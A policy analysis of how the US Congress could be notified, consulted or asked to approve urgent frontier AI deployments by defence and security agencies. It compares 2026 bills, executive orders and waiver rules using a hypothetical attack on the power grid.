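# How governments should notify and consult legislators about urgent frontier AI deployments

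## Urgent AI deployments and the ways a legislature can be involved

Governments acquire artificial intelligence much as they acquire other software. An agency picks a system, tests it, signs a contract and starts using it, which usually takes long enough for legislators to learn of it through budgets and reports. In an urgent deployment, the executive puts an AI system into real use within hours or days, too fast for the ordinary legislative process. The most important systems here are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time.

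A legislature can be told about an urgent AI deployment before or after it happens, give advice, vote on it, or investigate it later. Few laws specify which of these should happen when the executive deploys an AI system, and most of those are American. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older procedures for war, covert action, cyber operations, arms sales and emergencies.

### Who decides

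In the United States, the executive branch decides on urgent AI deployments, often at a level well below the president. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He also had the under secretary for research set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. (A waiver is an official's written decision, allowed by law or policy, to set a requirement aside in a particular case.) The memorandum mentions Congress only as a source of money.

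Civilian departments work similarly. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in 2026 so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer must coordinate with other officials and record the technical and operational reasons for a waiver, and cannot waive law, regulation or government-wide policy.

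Officials can therefore waive a department's own rules quickly and internally, but they cannot waive a statute that way. If a duty to notify Congress existed only in department policy, officials could waive it under the same pressure that made the deployment urgent.

### January to June 2026

Hegseth's January memorandum also required every departmental contract for AI services to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that suppliers could no longer add their own limits to those already in law. He said a supplier's usage policy might otherwise keep the military from using a model in lawful ways.

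Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not accept the change. It wanted to keep two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon held that a private company could not dictate how the government uses its tools in a national security emergency. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, which barred its products from the department's contracts. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using them. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both the designation and the president's directive (Fortune, 2026).

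The courts have since split. Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), attributes the split to the laws' wording: one requires the supplier to have a bad motive, while the appeals court read the other to require only a reasonable concern about risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse still thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

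On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. By its terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, and it gives Congress no part in the reviews. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order does almost nothing and wrote that "Congress MUST act" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

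Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who grants an exception must report it to two White House aides within 30 days. The memorandum does not mention Congress.

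Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomous weapons. The directive, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The official responsible for it told Breaking Defense (2023) that it bans no particular weapon. But senior officials must review any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt before its development and deployment. Army Recognition describes this review as additional to the Pentagon's normal weapons testing.

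The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and by early December no public report of a new text had appeared. The delay may be related to definitions, since Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, Congress has started on its own version. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, while the House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive and leave more to its judgment. The difference matters if a Pentagon board can waive whatever is not in statute.

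### Using a model and restricting a company

The Anthropic litigation was about the government telling its own agencies and contractors to stay away from one company's products, not about deploying AI. Lin (2026) blocked those orders but wrote that the ruling did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or stop it from lawfully moving to another supplier.

A government's own deployment involves its own staff, money and networks, while an order restricting a company's model affects someone else's property and business. A company that receives such an order knows about it, has lawyers and can be in court within days, as Anthropic was. When the government quietly deploys its own system, there may be nobody able to challenge the decision this way. The people affected may not know the system exists, and the supplier has every reason to stay on good terms with its customer. Legislators,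 if someone tells them, are then among the few people outside the executive who could object in time. Some proposals for approval by vote also cover emergency orders against companies, but the main subject here is the government's own use.

Anthropic's contract restrictions were in effect a private limit on public deployment, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could exclude a supplier for insisting on them. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not believe that Congress had meant the statute to force contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

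### Why legislators claim a part

"Any lawful use" gives a reason to involve the legislature, though Hegseth presumably did not intend it that way. If suppliers may not set limits and officials may waive their own, the only limits left are those in the law, which Congress writes.

Congress could in principle write all the limits in advance and leave the executive to apply them. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, doubts that this would work, because whether an AI system behaves safely depends on more design and testing choices than legislators can foresee. Judging one system is much easier than writing rules for every possible one. He compares judging a system to a confirmation hearing, where senators weigh a nominee's record and character without having defined good character in a statute.

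His other argument concerns the people AI would replace. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law, they can go to prison for breaking it, and some of them refuse bad orders or report them. Developers don't have to build any of these inhibitions into an AI system. A single dishonest official can also do only limited damage, whereas one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate confirms the heads of departments because so much depends on them. O'Keefe argues that if a department came to rely on a few AI systems to do its work, their design would matter at least as much.

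O'Keefe himself raises the main objections, which are that Congress is gridlocked, polarised and short of technical staff, so giving it a say could cripple the government's ability to use AI at all. He proposes giving Congress its own expert office and limiting the approval rule to dangerous fields, for which he suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. This addresses the lack of expertise better than the gridlock, which he mostly accepts as a drawback of oversight.

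His procedure also has no emergency track. It runs from prototype to testing, then to a report, negotiation and finally an act of Congress. That is reasonable for a system that searches mortgage applications for crimes, where a year's delay does little harm. For a system that officials need by tomorrow night, it amounts to a ban unless Congress has already approved that kind of use. The case for involving legislators is therefore fairly strong in general but much less settled when time is short, where it depends mostly on the procedure chosen.

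### The five procedures

Notice after deployment is the lightest form of legislative involvement. Notification means informing legislators of a decision without any duty to hear or follow their views. American law uses notice after the fact for some large decisions. The president can create a combatant command, one of the military's top-level headquarters, and has 60 days afterwards to notify Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which discusses a planned command for autonomous warfare. The same project can also involve a much stronger procedure, because the Senate must vote to approve the general or admiral who will lead the command.

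Notice before deployment usually comes with a fixed waiting period, during which the legislature can pass a law to stop the deployment. Lawyers call this "report and wait". If the legislature does nothing, the deployment goes ahead. In the United States, the president can veto such a law, so opponents may need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Some pending AI bills set notice periods, before or after the event.

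Consultation means that the government seeks legislators' views while the decision is still open, but is not bound by them. A telephone call to a committee chair after the secretary has signed the order is notification, even if the government calls it consultation.

Approval by vote comes in two forms. Under prior approval, the executive may not act until the legislature votes to allow it. Under a confirmation vote, the executive may act first but must stop if the legislature does not approve the action by a deadline. In both forms, the action is blocked or ends if the legislature does nothing, whereas under a waiting period it can go ahead. For a legislature that often fails to pass anything, this default may matter more than any other detail of the statute.

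After a deployment, committees can use their ordinary tool, the hearing, to question officials and demand documents. Hearings can examine a deployment more thoroughly than any of the other procedures because the events have already happened and records exist. The deployment does not depend on them, but their findings may lead to a new law or a smaller budget.

| Procedure | Information | Time | Influence | Veto |
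|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after deployment | Yes, but only once the system is running | None before the act | Only over what happens next | No |
| Notice before, with a waiting period | Yes, before the act | The fixed period | Some, because officials may change a plan to avoid a fight | Only by passing a law in time |
| Consultation | Whatever officials choose or have to share | No guaranteed minimum | Yes, but officials may ignore the advice | No |
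| Approval by vote | Usually a good deal, because members want a case before they vote | Until the vote, or until the deadline for a confirmation vote | Strong, since members can attach conditions | Yes, and inaction is enough |
| Hearings after deployment | Potentially the fullest, but late | None before the act | Over later laws, budgets and conduct | No |

A statute can combine several of these, for instance immediate notice with a confirmation vote some weeks later.

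### A hypothetical case: the power grid

The following case is hypothetical.

- Hour 0: the government detects an attack on the networks that control the power grid.
- Hour 36: the defence department lets a frontier model act on those networks.
- Day 10: the attack ends, but the system stays on.
- Day 40: the developer replaces the model with a new version.

"Act" here means that the model can change things on the networks, not merely advise the people who run them. It also matters that the department itself deploys the model. The June executive order tells officials to help local utilities get access to frontier models where appropriate, but a utility that ran one on its own equipment would be making a private decision, however much federal help it had.

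Any procedure that must come before deployment is hardest to carry out in the first 36 hours. A waiting period of even two days would hold the model back while the attack continued, unless the statute had an exception for emergencies. Prior approval would require both chambers to pass a law in a day and a half. There could be time to consult legislators, at least a handful of them. Directive 3000.09 probably would not add a check, since it governs weapons and a model that shuts an intruder out of a control system does not look much like one. A model that struck back at the attacker's computers might count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and a definition of that kind could change which models the directive covers.

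By day 10, the argument from speed no longer applies, but the system can keep running without anyone deciding that it should. A duty that applies only at deployment would not cover this situation. The department now has a powerful model with standing access to civilian infrastructure, obtained under conditions that no longer hold. This looks closer to the domestic military deployments on O'Keefe's list than anything that happened at hour 36. He suggests expiry dates for risky deployments, which would at least force somebody to decide whether to keep the system running.

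The model replacement on day 40 is less dramatic and probably much more common. The Pentagon aims to field the latest models within 30 days of their release, so replacing one version with another is routine. Any tests officials ran at hour 36, and anything they told Congress about them, concerned the old model. The June memorandum helps a little by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system on which personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If the department follows that policy, an official has to approve the replacement, and a legislature could attach a duty to that approval. O'Keefe proposes that Congress specify in advance which changes an approval covers, for example by allowing security fixes and forbidding adaptation to riskier uses, but a new model doing the same job does not clearly fit either category.

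## Which events should trigger the duty to tell the legislature

A law that requires officials to notify legislators, consult them or wait for their vote must specify when that duty applies. It has to define which AI systems it covers, what counts as deploying one, and which circumstances are urgent enough to justify a quicker procedure. If the definitions leave out a deployment, even a strict procedure won't apply to it. For example, a strict approval rule for autonomous weapons would give Congress no say over a model running on the power grid.

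Three American bills from 2026 contain useful wording. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), which deals mainly with weapons, on 8 June. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the House version of the annual defence bill, concerns the quick adoption of new AI models.

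Both Senate bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. The defence bill has got further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed it by 216 to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to get enough votes to start debating its own version. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it at the same time as defence spending. The House committee's May draft of Section 1512 may therefore still change.

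### Which systems count

S. 4656 defines the systems by their use. The secretary of defence must designate six categories of "high-consequence" application:

- selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or launching or detonating them
- supporting decisions about lethal targeting, for instance by recommending targets
- supporting cyber operations that officials intend to have effects outside the department's own systems, or that are reasonably likely to
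- autonomous weapons, including those with a human supervisor
- identifying, tracking or scoring Americans inside the United States
- any other category in which the secretary sees a material risk of death, unlawful force, major mission failure or similar harm

(Section 6 of the bill bans the nuclear uses outright, so a notice about one should never arrive.)

A list of uses ties the duty to notify to the harm a system could cause. A simple program that recommends targets would require notice, but even the most capable model would not if it only drafted letters. The list also applies regardless of who built the system or how it works, so Congress would not have to rewrite it for each new technology. O'Keefe's list of dangerous fields has the same advantage.

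This approach depends on somebody foreseeing the uses. The catch-all category is meant to cover uses the other categories miss, but only the secretary can add to it, and a secretary who would rather not send notices has little reason to. The bill's general definition of a high-consequence application also mentions logistics and decision support in time-sensitive operations. Neither appears among the six categories, so the secretary could probably leave both out.

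Schiff's bill, S. 4697, starts from a class of weapon, as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. The bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The equivalent phrase in S. 4656 is "select and engage". On its face, the "or" would bring in weapon systems that only pick out targets, but section 10 of S. 4697 exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, which removes much of what the "or" adds.

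Officials have worked with the category of autonomous weapons since 2012, and a missile is easier to recognise than a "high-consequence application". But a trigger limited to autonomous weapons leaves out everything else. Section 10 exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and autonomous systems that are not weapons from the bill's design requirements and senior review. It even exempts them from section 7, which bans uses unrelated to weapons, such as inferring a person's religion. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out cyberspace capabilities too. If so, even a model that struck back at an attacker's computers would probably escape the requirements of both the bill and the directive.

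A law could instead cover a class of models. S. 4656 defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" as a general-purpose or other large model that the secretary designates as significant for national security because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. This definition determines which contractors must report security incidents and worrying model behaviour to the department, which must then inform Congress. The bill does not use the definition for its notices of deployment.

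Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act uses a class of models for a similar purpose. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would report dangerous incidents within seven days. Commerce would tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The government could start using one of these models without triggering either report, provided no dangerous incident occurred.

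A model-based rule for deployments would cover uses that nobody had thought to list. It would also cover a lot of harmless office work and miss small, specialised programs that control something dangerous.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. The June executive order uses a classified benchmark to determine which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes the thresholds as measures of cybersecurity capability, so a model that is dangerous for another reason might not qualify. The White House finalised its framework for testing these models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. If a statute used this definition, most legislators could not tell which deployments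 they should have been told about. Gillibrand's definition avoids the secret benchmark but leaves the designation to the secretary, so the official responsible for giving notice would also decide whether it was required.

### Which act counts as deployment

S. 4656 defines "operational deployment" as using an AI system in support of a military mission, a contingency or other real-world military activity. Testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment don't count. This distinction is sensible because it lets engineers test systems without notifying Congress, while preventing officials from avoiding notification by calling a live operation a pilot project.

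The word "category" is a problem because the secretary must notify the armed services committees only of the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence application. If the department already uses AI to recommend targets when the bill becomes law, the first deployment in that category has already happened, and on a literal reading the secretary would never have to notify the committees about it. Even for a new category, one notice would cover every later system.

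Gillibrand may not have intended this. The notice must describe "the application" and summarise its testing, which makes sense for a single system but hardly for a whole category. The department's lawyers could still rely on the literal wording. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring notice for each new application.

S. 4697 deals better with changes after approval. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Their approval does not cover a variant that differs materially in its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, targets, or the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. Such a variant needs a new analysis, review and risk assessment. But all of this happens inside the Pentagon, and Congress would hear about changes, if at all, through the bill's six-monthly reports.

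S. 4656 lists almost the same five items in its separate rules for the few kinds of autonomous weapon it permits. When the secretary certifies such a weapon to Congress before fielding it, the certificate must list any substantial modification since an earlier certificate. The bill does not clearly require a new certificate after a modification, and nothing similar applies to cyber operations or targeting software.

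### Why frequent updates strain a first-deployment rule

Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would put Hegseth's 30-day goal into law. The department's chief digital and AI officer would set up a framework for meeting it on the department's shared AI platforms. The framework would include security testing, faster authorisation and a registry that tracks each system's version history, performance and security status. The officer would report progress each year through fiscal year 2030 to the congressional defense committees (the armed services committees and defence appropriators of both chambers).

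Congress would thus learn how quickly the department installs new models, but not necessarily which ones or for what purpose. The committee is willing to require advance notice of other changes. Section 1502 of the same draft would bar the secretary from moving a cybersecurity function from one office to another until 15 days after notifying the same committees, which is more warning than the draft would require for installing a new frontier model.

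This is partly defensible. Section 1512 applies only to centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department, and excludes platforms for a single program or mission. Much of what runs on a shared platform will be routine, and an annual report may be enough for a better drafting assistant. But a model available across the department is easier to put to more serious use later.

A rule that covers only the first deployment suits equipment such as a missile, which changes little for years after the military fields it. The system behind a frontier AI deployment can change several times a year while its use stays the same, so even a careful notice sent to the committees in January might describe a retired model by December.

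The changes between models can also be large. Tom's Hardware reports that in April a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If an agency replaced an older model with one like this, the application would look the same on paper, but the new model might be able to break into systems the old one could not. The old model's test results would show little about this ability. Section 1512 would still encourage the department to reuse documents from earlier security approvals, which saves time but adds to the risk that officials rely on tests of a different model.

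Most updates will be less dramatic, and a duty to report every one would be absurd. The word "materially" in S. 4697 is supposed to separate important changes from trivial ones. It is less clear than it seems when applied to a language model, because each new version changes the algorithm in some sense and officials may not know how much the behaviour has changed until they test it. Section 1513 of the House draft would also leave the matter to the Pentagon, by having it write procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after material changes to their software, models or data.

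A more practical test would be whether the original notice is still accurate. The notice under S. 4656 must set out the mission, the testing, the main safeguards and limitations, and the people accountable for the system. If a new version makes any of this information out of date, the department could send a one-page correction. Officials can apply this test without a general definition of what is material, and a security patch that changes none of the listed facts would not require a correction.

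### Who decides that a deployment is urgent

Under S. 4656, the secretary may send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, instead of 15 days before it, if he determines that there are "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States". He must explain the circumstances in a statement that accompanies the notice. The bill gives nobody the power to overrule him. The committees can object after reading the statement, but by then the system may have been running for two days.

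"Extraordinary circumstances" is a loose test because it does not require an attack, an enemy or even a deadline. An administration that regards slowness as a danger, as Trump's June memorandum suggests this one does, could call a rival country's new model an extraordinary circumstance. If it did so every few months, late notice would become normal.

"Imminent threat" would be a stricter test for late notice, though none of the three bills uses it that way. The secretary would have to identify a particular danger and explain why it was close. An attack on the power grid would qualify, but a rival's new model probably would not. The phrase can also exclude real emergencies. Suppose investigators find that an intruder has hidden software in a dam's controls and doesn't seem ready to use it. The harm may be months away, but the investigators need to act tonight, before the intruder notices them.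 A good test would depend on how soon officials must act, which can differ from how soon the harm would come.

S. 4697 has a test of this kind in its exemption for certain defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. The exemption applies when the time between detecting a threat and having to intercept it is too short for a person to authorise each shot, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. Investigators could later use the system's records to check both the time available and the time a person would have needed.

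Congress could adapt the comparison to its own procedures by requiring officials to show that they had less time than the skipped procedure would take. A short classified notice takes perhaps an hour to write and send, so few emergencies would justify sending none beforehand. Consulting a few senior members might take most of a day, and a vote usually takes far longer. An emergency could then excuse the department from waiting for a vote but not from making a telephone call. A single finding of "extraordinary circumstances" that applied to every procedure would excuse the department from all of them at once.

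How much a loose definition of urgency matters also depends on what a finding of urgency allows the department to do. Under S. 4656, the finding only lets it delay the notice. A senior official must still approve the application in writing, after testing and legal review "as appropriate to the application", and the bill has no emergency exception to this requirement. However, officials short of time would be under considerable pressure to read the quoted phrase loosely. The case for a tighter definition and some outside review would be much stronger if the finding let the department skip a vote altogether.

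### The power grid case

The table shows how the bills would apply to the hypothetical grid case at three points: the deployment at hour 36, the end of the attack on day 10 and the new model on day 40. It also includes a hypothetical rule requiring notice whenever the department first uses a designated frontier model in a real operation.

| Trigger | Hour 36 | Day 10 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (S. 4656) | Notice, if this is the first deployment in the cyber category | No notice | No notice |
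| Class of weapon (S. 4697) | No review, because of the cyber exemption | No review | No review |
| New models on shared platforms (House Armed Services Committee) | Probably does not apply to a single mission | Same | Same |
| Class of model (imaginary rule) | Notice, if the secretary has designated the model | No notice | Notice, if the secretary has designated the new version |

The weapons bill would still keep Congress partly informed. Its reporting duties have no cyber exemption, and they include after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI. The committees might therefore read about the grid deployment up to six months afterward.

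S. 4656 does better, because a model acting on utilities' networks plainly has effects outside the department's own systems. The bill does not distinguish attack from defence, so a purely protective operation counts. The department could still avoid giving notice in two ways. First, the cyber category excludes systems the department controls as well as those it owns. If the utilities handed over control of their networks for the emergency, a lawyer could argue that the networks had become "Department-controlled" and that the category no longer applied. The argument is strained but not frivolous. Second, the word "initial" means the category requires notice only once, and an earlier AI-assisted cyber operation abroad could already have triggered it. None of the bills would require notice if the Department of Homeland Security, rather than the Pentagon, ran the model.

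No trigger in the table applies on Day 10, because nobody deploys anything. But the purpose has changed from stopping an attack to guarding against another. The weapons bill's list includes a change of mission, which would cover this if Congress extended the list to cyber systems and had the result sent to its own committees.

The same extension would cover day 40, when the algorithm changes. The case for fresh notice then is fairly strong, since the committees have information about the old model and no emergency justifies haste. The developer's release schedule has set the date, so the department could notify them beforehand without risk to the grid.

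### Broad triggers and too many notices

Officials will apply these definitions under pressure and often in secret. If the wording is ambiguous, they will tend to conclude that they need not write to Congress. A broad trigger leaves less room for that conclusion. An unnecessary notice wastes a few hours of staff time, but a missing one is hard to correct because the people who would object don't know there is anything to object to. A broad trigger also suits general-purpose models, since the same model can draft letters and search a network for intruders.

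The objection to requiring notice of every change is that committees would receive too many notices to read carefully. If a department had three suppliers that each released a new version every two months, and each version went into twenty applications, the rule would produce 360 notices a year. Officials would write them from a template, committee staff would skim them, and an important notice would be hard to tell from the rest.

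Congress already orders many reports. The House Armed Services Committee's May document covers the work of one of seven subcommittees. Besides the bill's own reporting duties, it contains 24 "items of special interest", many of which require a report or briefing, on subjects from shelf-stable blood to reusable hypersonic aircraft. At least five of them share a deadline of 1 December 2026. Section 1513 would add a report on AI policy every six months until the end of 2032. Members are unlikely to study all of these reports closely, but that may be a reason to cut reports on other subjects rather than those on frontier models.

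The objection to separate notices for every update is right, but Congress could address it by keeping the definition broad and varying the form of notice. A prompt individual notice makes sense when a model can act on systems or people outside the department, or when officials have used an emergency to shorten the normal testing. For everything else, cleared committee staff could consult a register. The registry in section 1512 would already hold much of the information for shared platforms, so the main extra work would be extending it to single missions and giving the committees a login.

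## Notice given after deployment

American law requires after-the-fact notice about AI mainly when the Pentagon exempts autonomous weapons from its internal review. Proposals from 2026 would cut the deadline for that notice from 30 days to five and require much more information.

### What a notice law has to settle

The law must say who receives the notice. Military notices usually go to the congressional defense committees, which know the armed forces well but lack expertise in other subjects, such as electricity supply. Notifying other committees too brings in members who understand those subjects, though each extra recipient makes a leak slightly more likely.

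A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. If the period starts when an official signs a document, the committees can easily tell whether a notice was late, but the official may sign long before anybody uses the system. Starting the period at first use ties the deadline more closely to the actual deployment, but could lead to disputes about what counted as first use.

A notice that names the system and gives the reason for deploying it is enough for a committee to ask for a briefing. To judge whether the deployment is sensible, members also need test results, the limits on where and how long the system will operate, and the procedure for switching it off.

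American statutes often call for an unclassified notice and let the secretary add a classified annex. More staff can read an unclassified document, and members can discuss it in public. But the secretary decides what goes in the annex and may put almost everything there.

Finally, the law has to deal with inaction by Congress or the department. If Congress does nothing after receiving a notice, the system keeps running. If the department never sends one, the result depends on the statute. Congress could provide that a late notice ends the authority to use the system or cuts off its funding. Otherwise the main sanction is the committees' anger, if they find out. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, raised the wider problem of enforcement in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, asking what the point of such laws would be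 if people who broke them got only a reprimand.

### The laws on autonomous weapons

Congress has passed notice requirements in three successive defence acts. All of them rest on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes and can rewrite.

According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive itself, and to explain what it changed and why. The new version that Trump ordered in June should therefore lead to a briefing, but the Pentagon could apply the new rules for a month before giving it.

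Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires an annual report, through 2029, on the department's approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The reports must include weapons for which the review was waived. They give the committees an overview, but an urgent deployment may be over before the next report arrives.

Three senior officials normally have to approve a weapon at each stage of the directive's review. Basumallik and colleagues explain that any of them can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review because of an "urgent military need". AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the enacted text, which requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver will probably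 last. It must be unclassified, with a classified annex if the secretary thinks one necessary.

The notice gives Congress little information, since the department need not send test results, say where it will use the weapon or describe any safeguards. Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the annual reports under section 1066, and Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that this lets Congress see the department's legal analysis. But because the reviews come with the annual report and not with the notice, members may learn of a waiver many months before they learn why the department's lawyers thought the weapon lawful.

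Thirty days is also long enough for a three-week waiver to begin and end before the notice is due. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department must state a waiver's "anticipated duration" but need not tell anyone when it extends the waiver beyond that. They suggest requiring an update for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date, because a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual reports.

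A more basic weakness is that the duty depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Hegseth could not avoid Section 1061 by replacing the directive, since it also covers waivers under "any successor directive", but he could narrow the review. If a new directive no longer required approval for some class of weapons, those weapons would need no waiver, and the department would have no waiver to notify the committees about. The committees would still get the briefing on the change, and perhaps an entry in the annual report.

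Waivers from the Barrier Removal Board raise a similar problem, because a lawyer might argue that the board grants them through its own powers and not "under" the directive. That reading would defeat the obvious purpose of section 1061, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out.

Section 1061 also does not require anyone to publish the notices, even the unclassified part. So if the public hears of no waivers, the Pentagon may have issued none, or it may have issued several and told the committees about each one.

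### Proposals for faster and fuller notice

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on 17 March. It would ban the department from using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also ban AI that launches or detonates nuclear weapons, and AI that monitors people in the United States without an individual legal basis. Only the autonomous weapons ban can be waived. Her office's summary, also titled *AI Guardrails Act*, doesn't mention the waiver.

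The waiver is demanding on paper. The secretary must sign it personally, for up to a year at a time. He must certify to the congressional defense committees that "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security require it. He must also certify that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result contrary to the commander's intent, based on the operators' documented error rate in equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

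Within five days of issuing a waiver, either for formal development or for fielding, the secretary must notify Congress. The notice has to cover:

- the reasons for the waiver and its expected length
- the system's performance and test results under realistic conditions
- the training and tactics that go with it
- when and where the military will use it
- the measures against unintended attacks
- how operators switch it on and off
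- how the department will monitor it afterwards

As under section 1061, the notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The secretary must send another notice within five days of any modification that substantially changes the algorithms, missions or other features listed in Schiff's bill. This rule is clearer than its equivalent in Gillibrand's bill.

In an urgent deployment, the error-rate certificate would be a bigger obstacle than the notice. Somebody must already have measured how often trained people make mistakes at the same job and tested the system realistically. The military may have good records for some familiar tasks, such as identifying aircraft, but it may have no human error rate to use as a comparison for a task that no person has ever done at the machine's speed. The secretary could not honestly sign the certificate within 36 hours unless most of the testing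 had happened before the emergency, which may be what Slotkin wants.

The comparison also appears to count mistakes per decision, not per day. If trained operators assess 20 targets a day and get one in 100 wrong, they make one mistake every five days. A machine with the same error rate that assessed 2,000 targets a day would make 20 mistakes a day and still pass.

The bill is unclear about when the committees must receive the certificate. The secretary may waive the ban "if" he certifies the facts to them, which suggests that the certificate must come first. Another paragraph lets him send the certificate with the notice, up to five days after issuing the waiver. The text is worth clarifying because, under the first reading, a waiver would have no effect if the department didn't send the certificate.

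Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted a shorter version for the House floor, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons from using AI in "offensive lethal force" without appropriate levels of human judgment, and let the secretary waive the ban if an "imminent threat" to national security required it. It defines urgency more strictly than Slotkin's version, but almost everything else is looser. The secretary could delegate the decision, set any duration for the waiver and ignore error rates.

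| | Section 1061 (enacted) | S. 4113 (bill) | Barrett's amendment (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for a waiver | "Urgent military need", under the directive | "Extraordinary circumstances", plus the error-rate certificate | "Imminent threat" |
| Longest waiver | No limit | One year, renewable | No limit |
| Deadline for notice | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Recipients | Congressional defense committees | Congress, with a certificate to the congressional defense committees | Congress, with a report to the congressional defense committees |
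| Safeguards described | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test results included | No | Yes | No |
| Notice of later modifications | No | Yes, if substantial | No |

Barrett's report would also have to describe the mission or operational context, which section 1061 does not require. A month later, he joined two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, in introducing a separate bill that relies more on direct limits. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not use AI.

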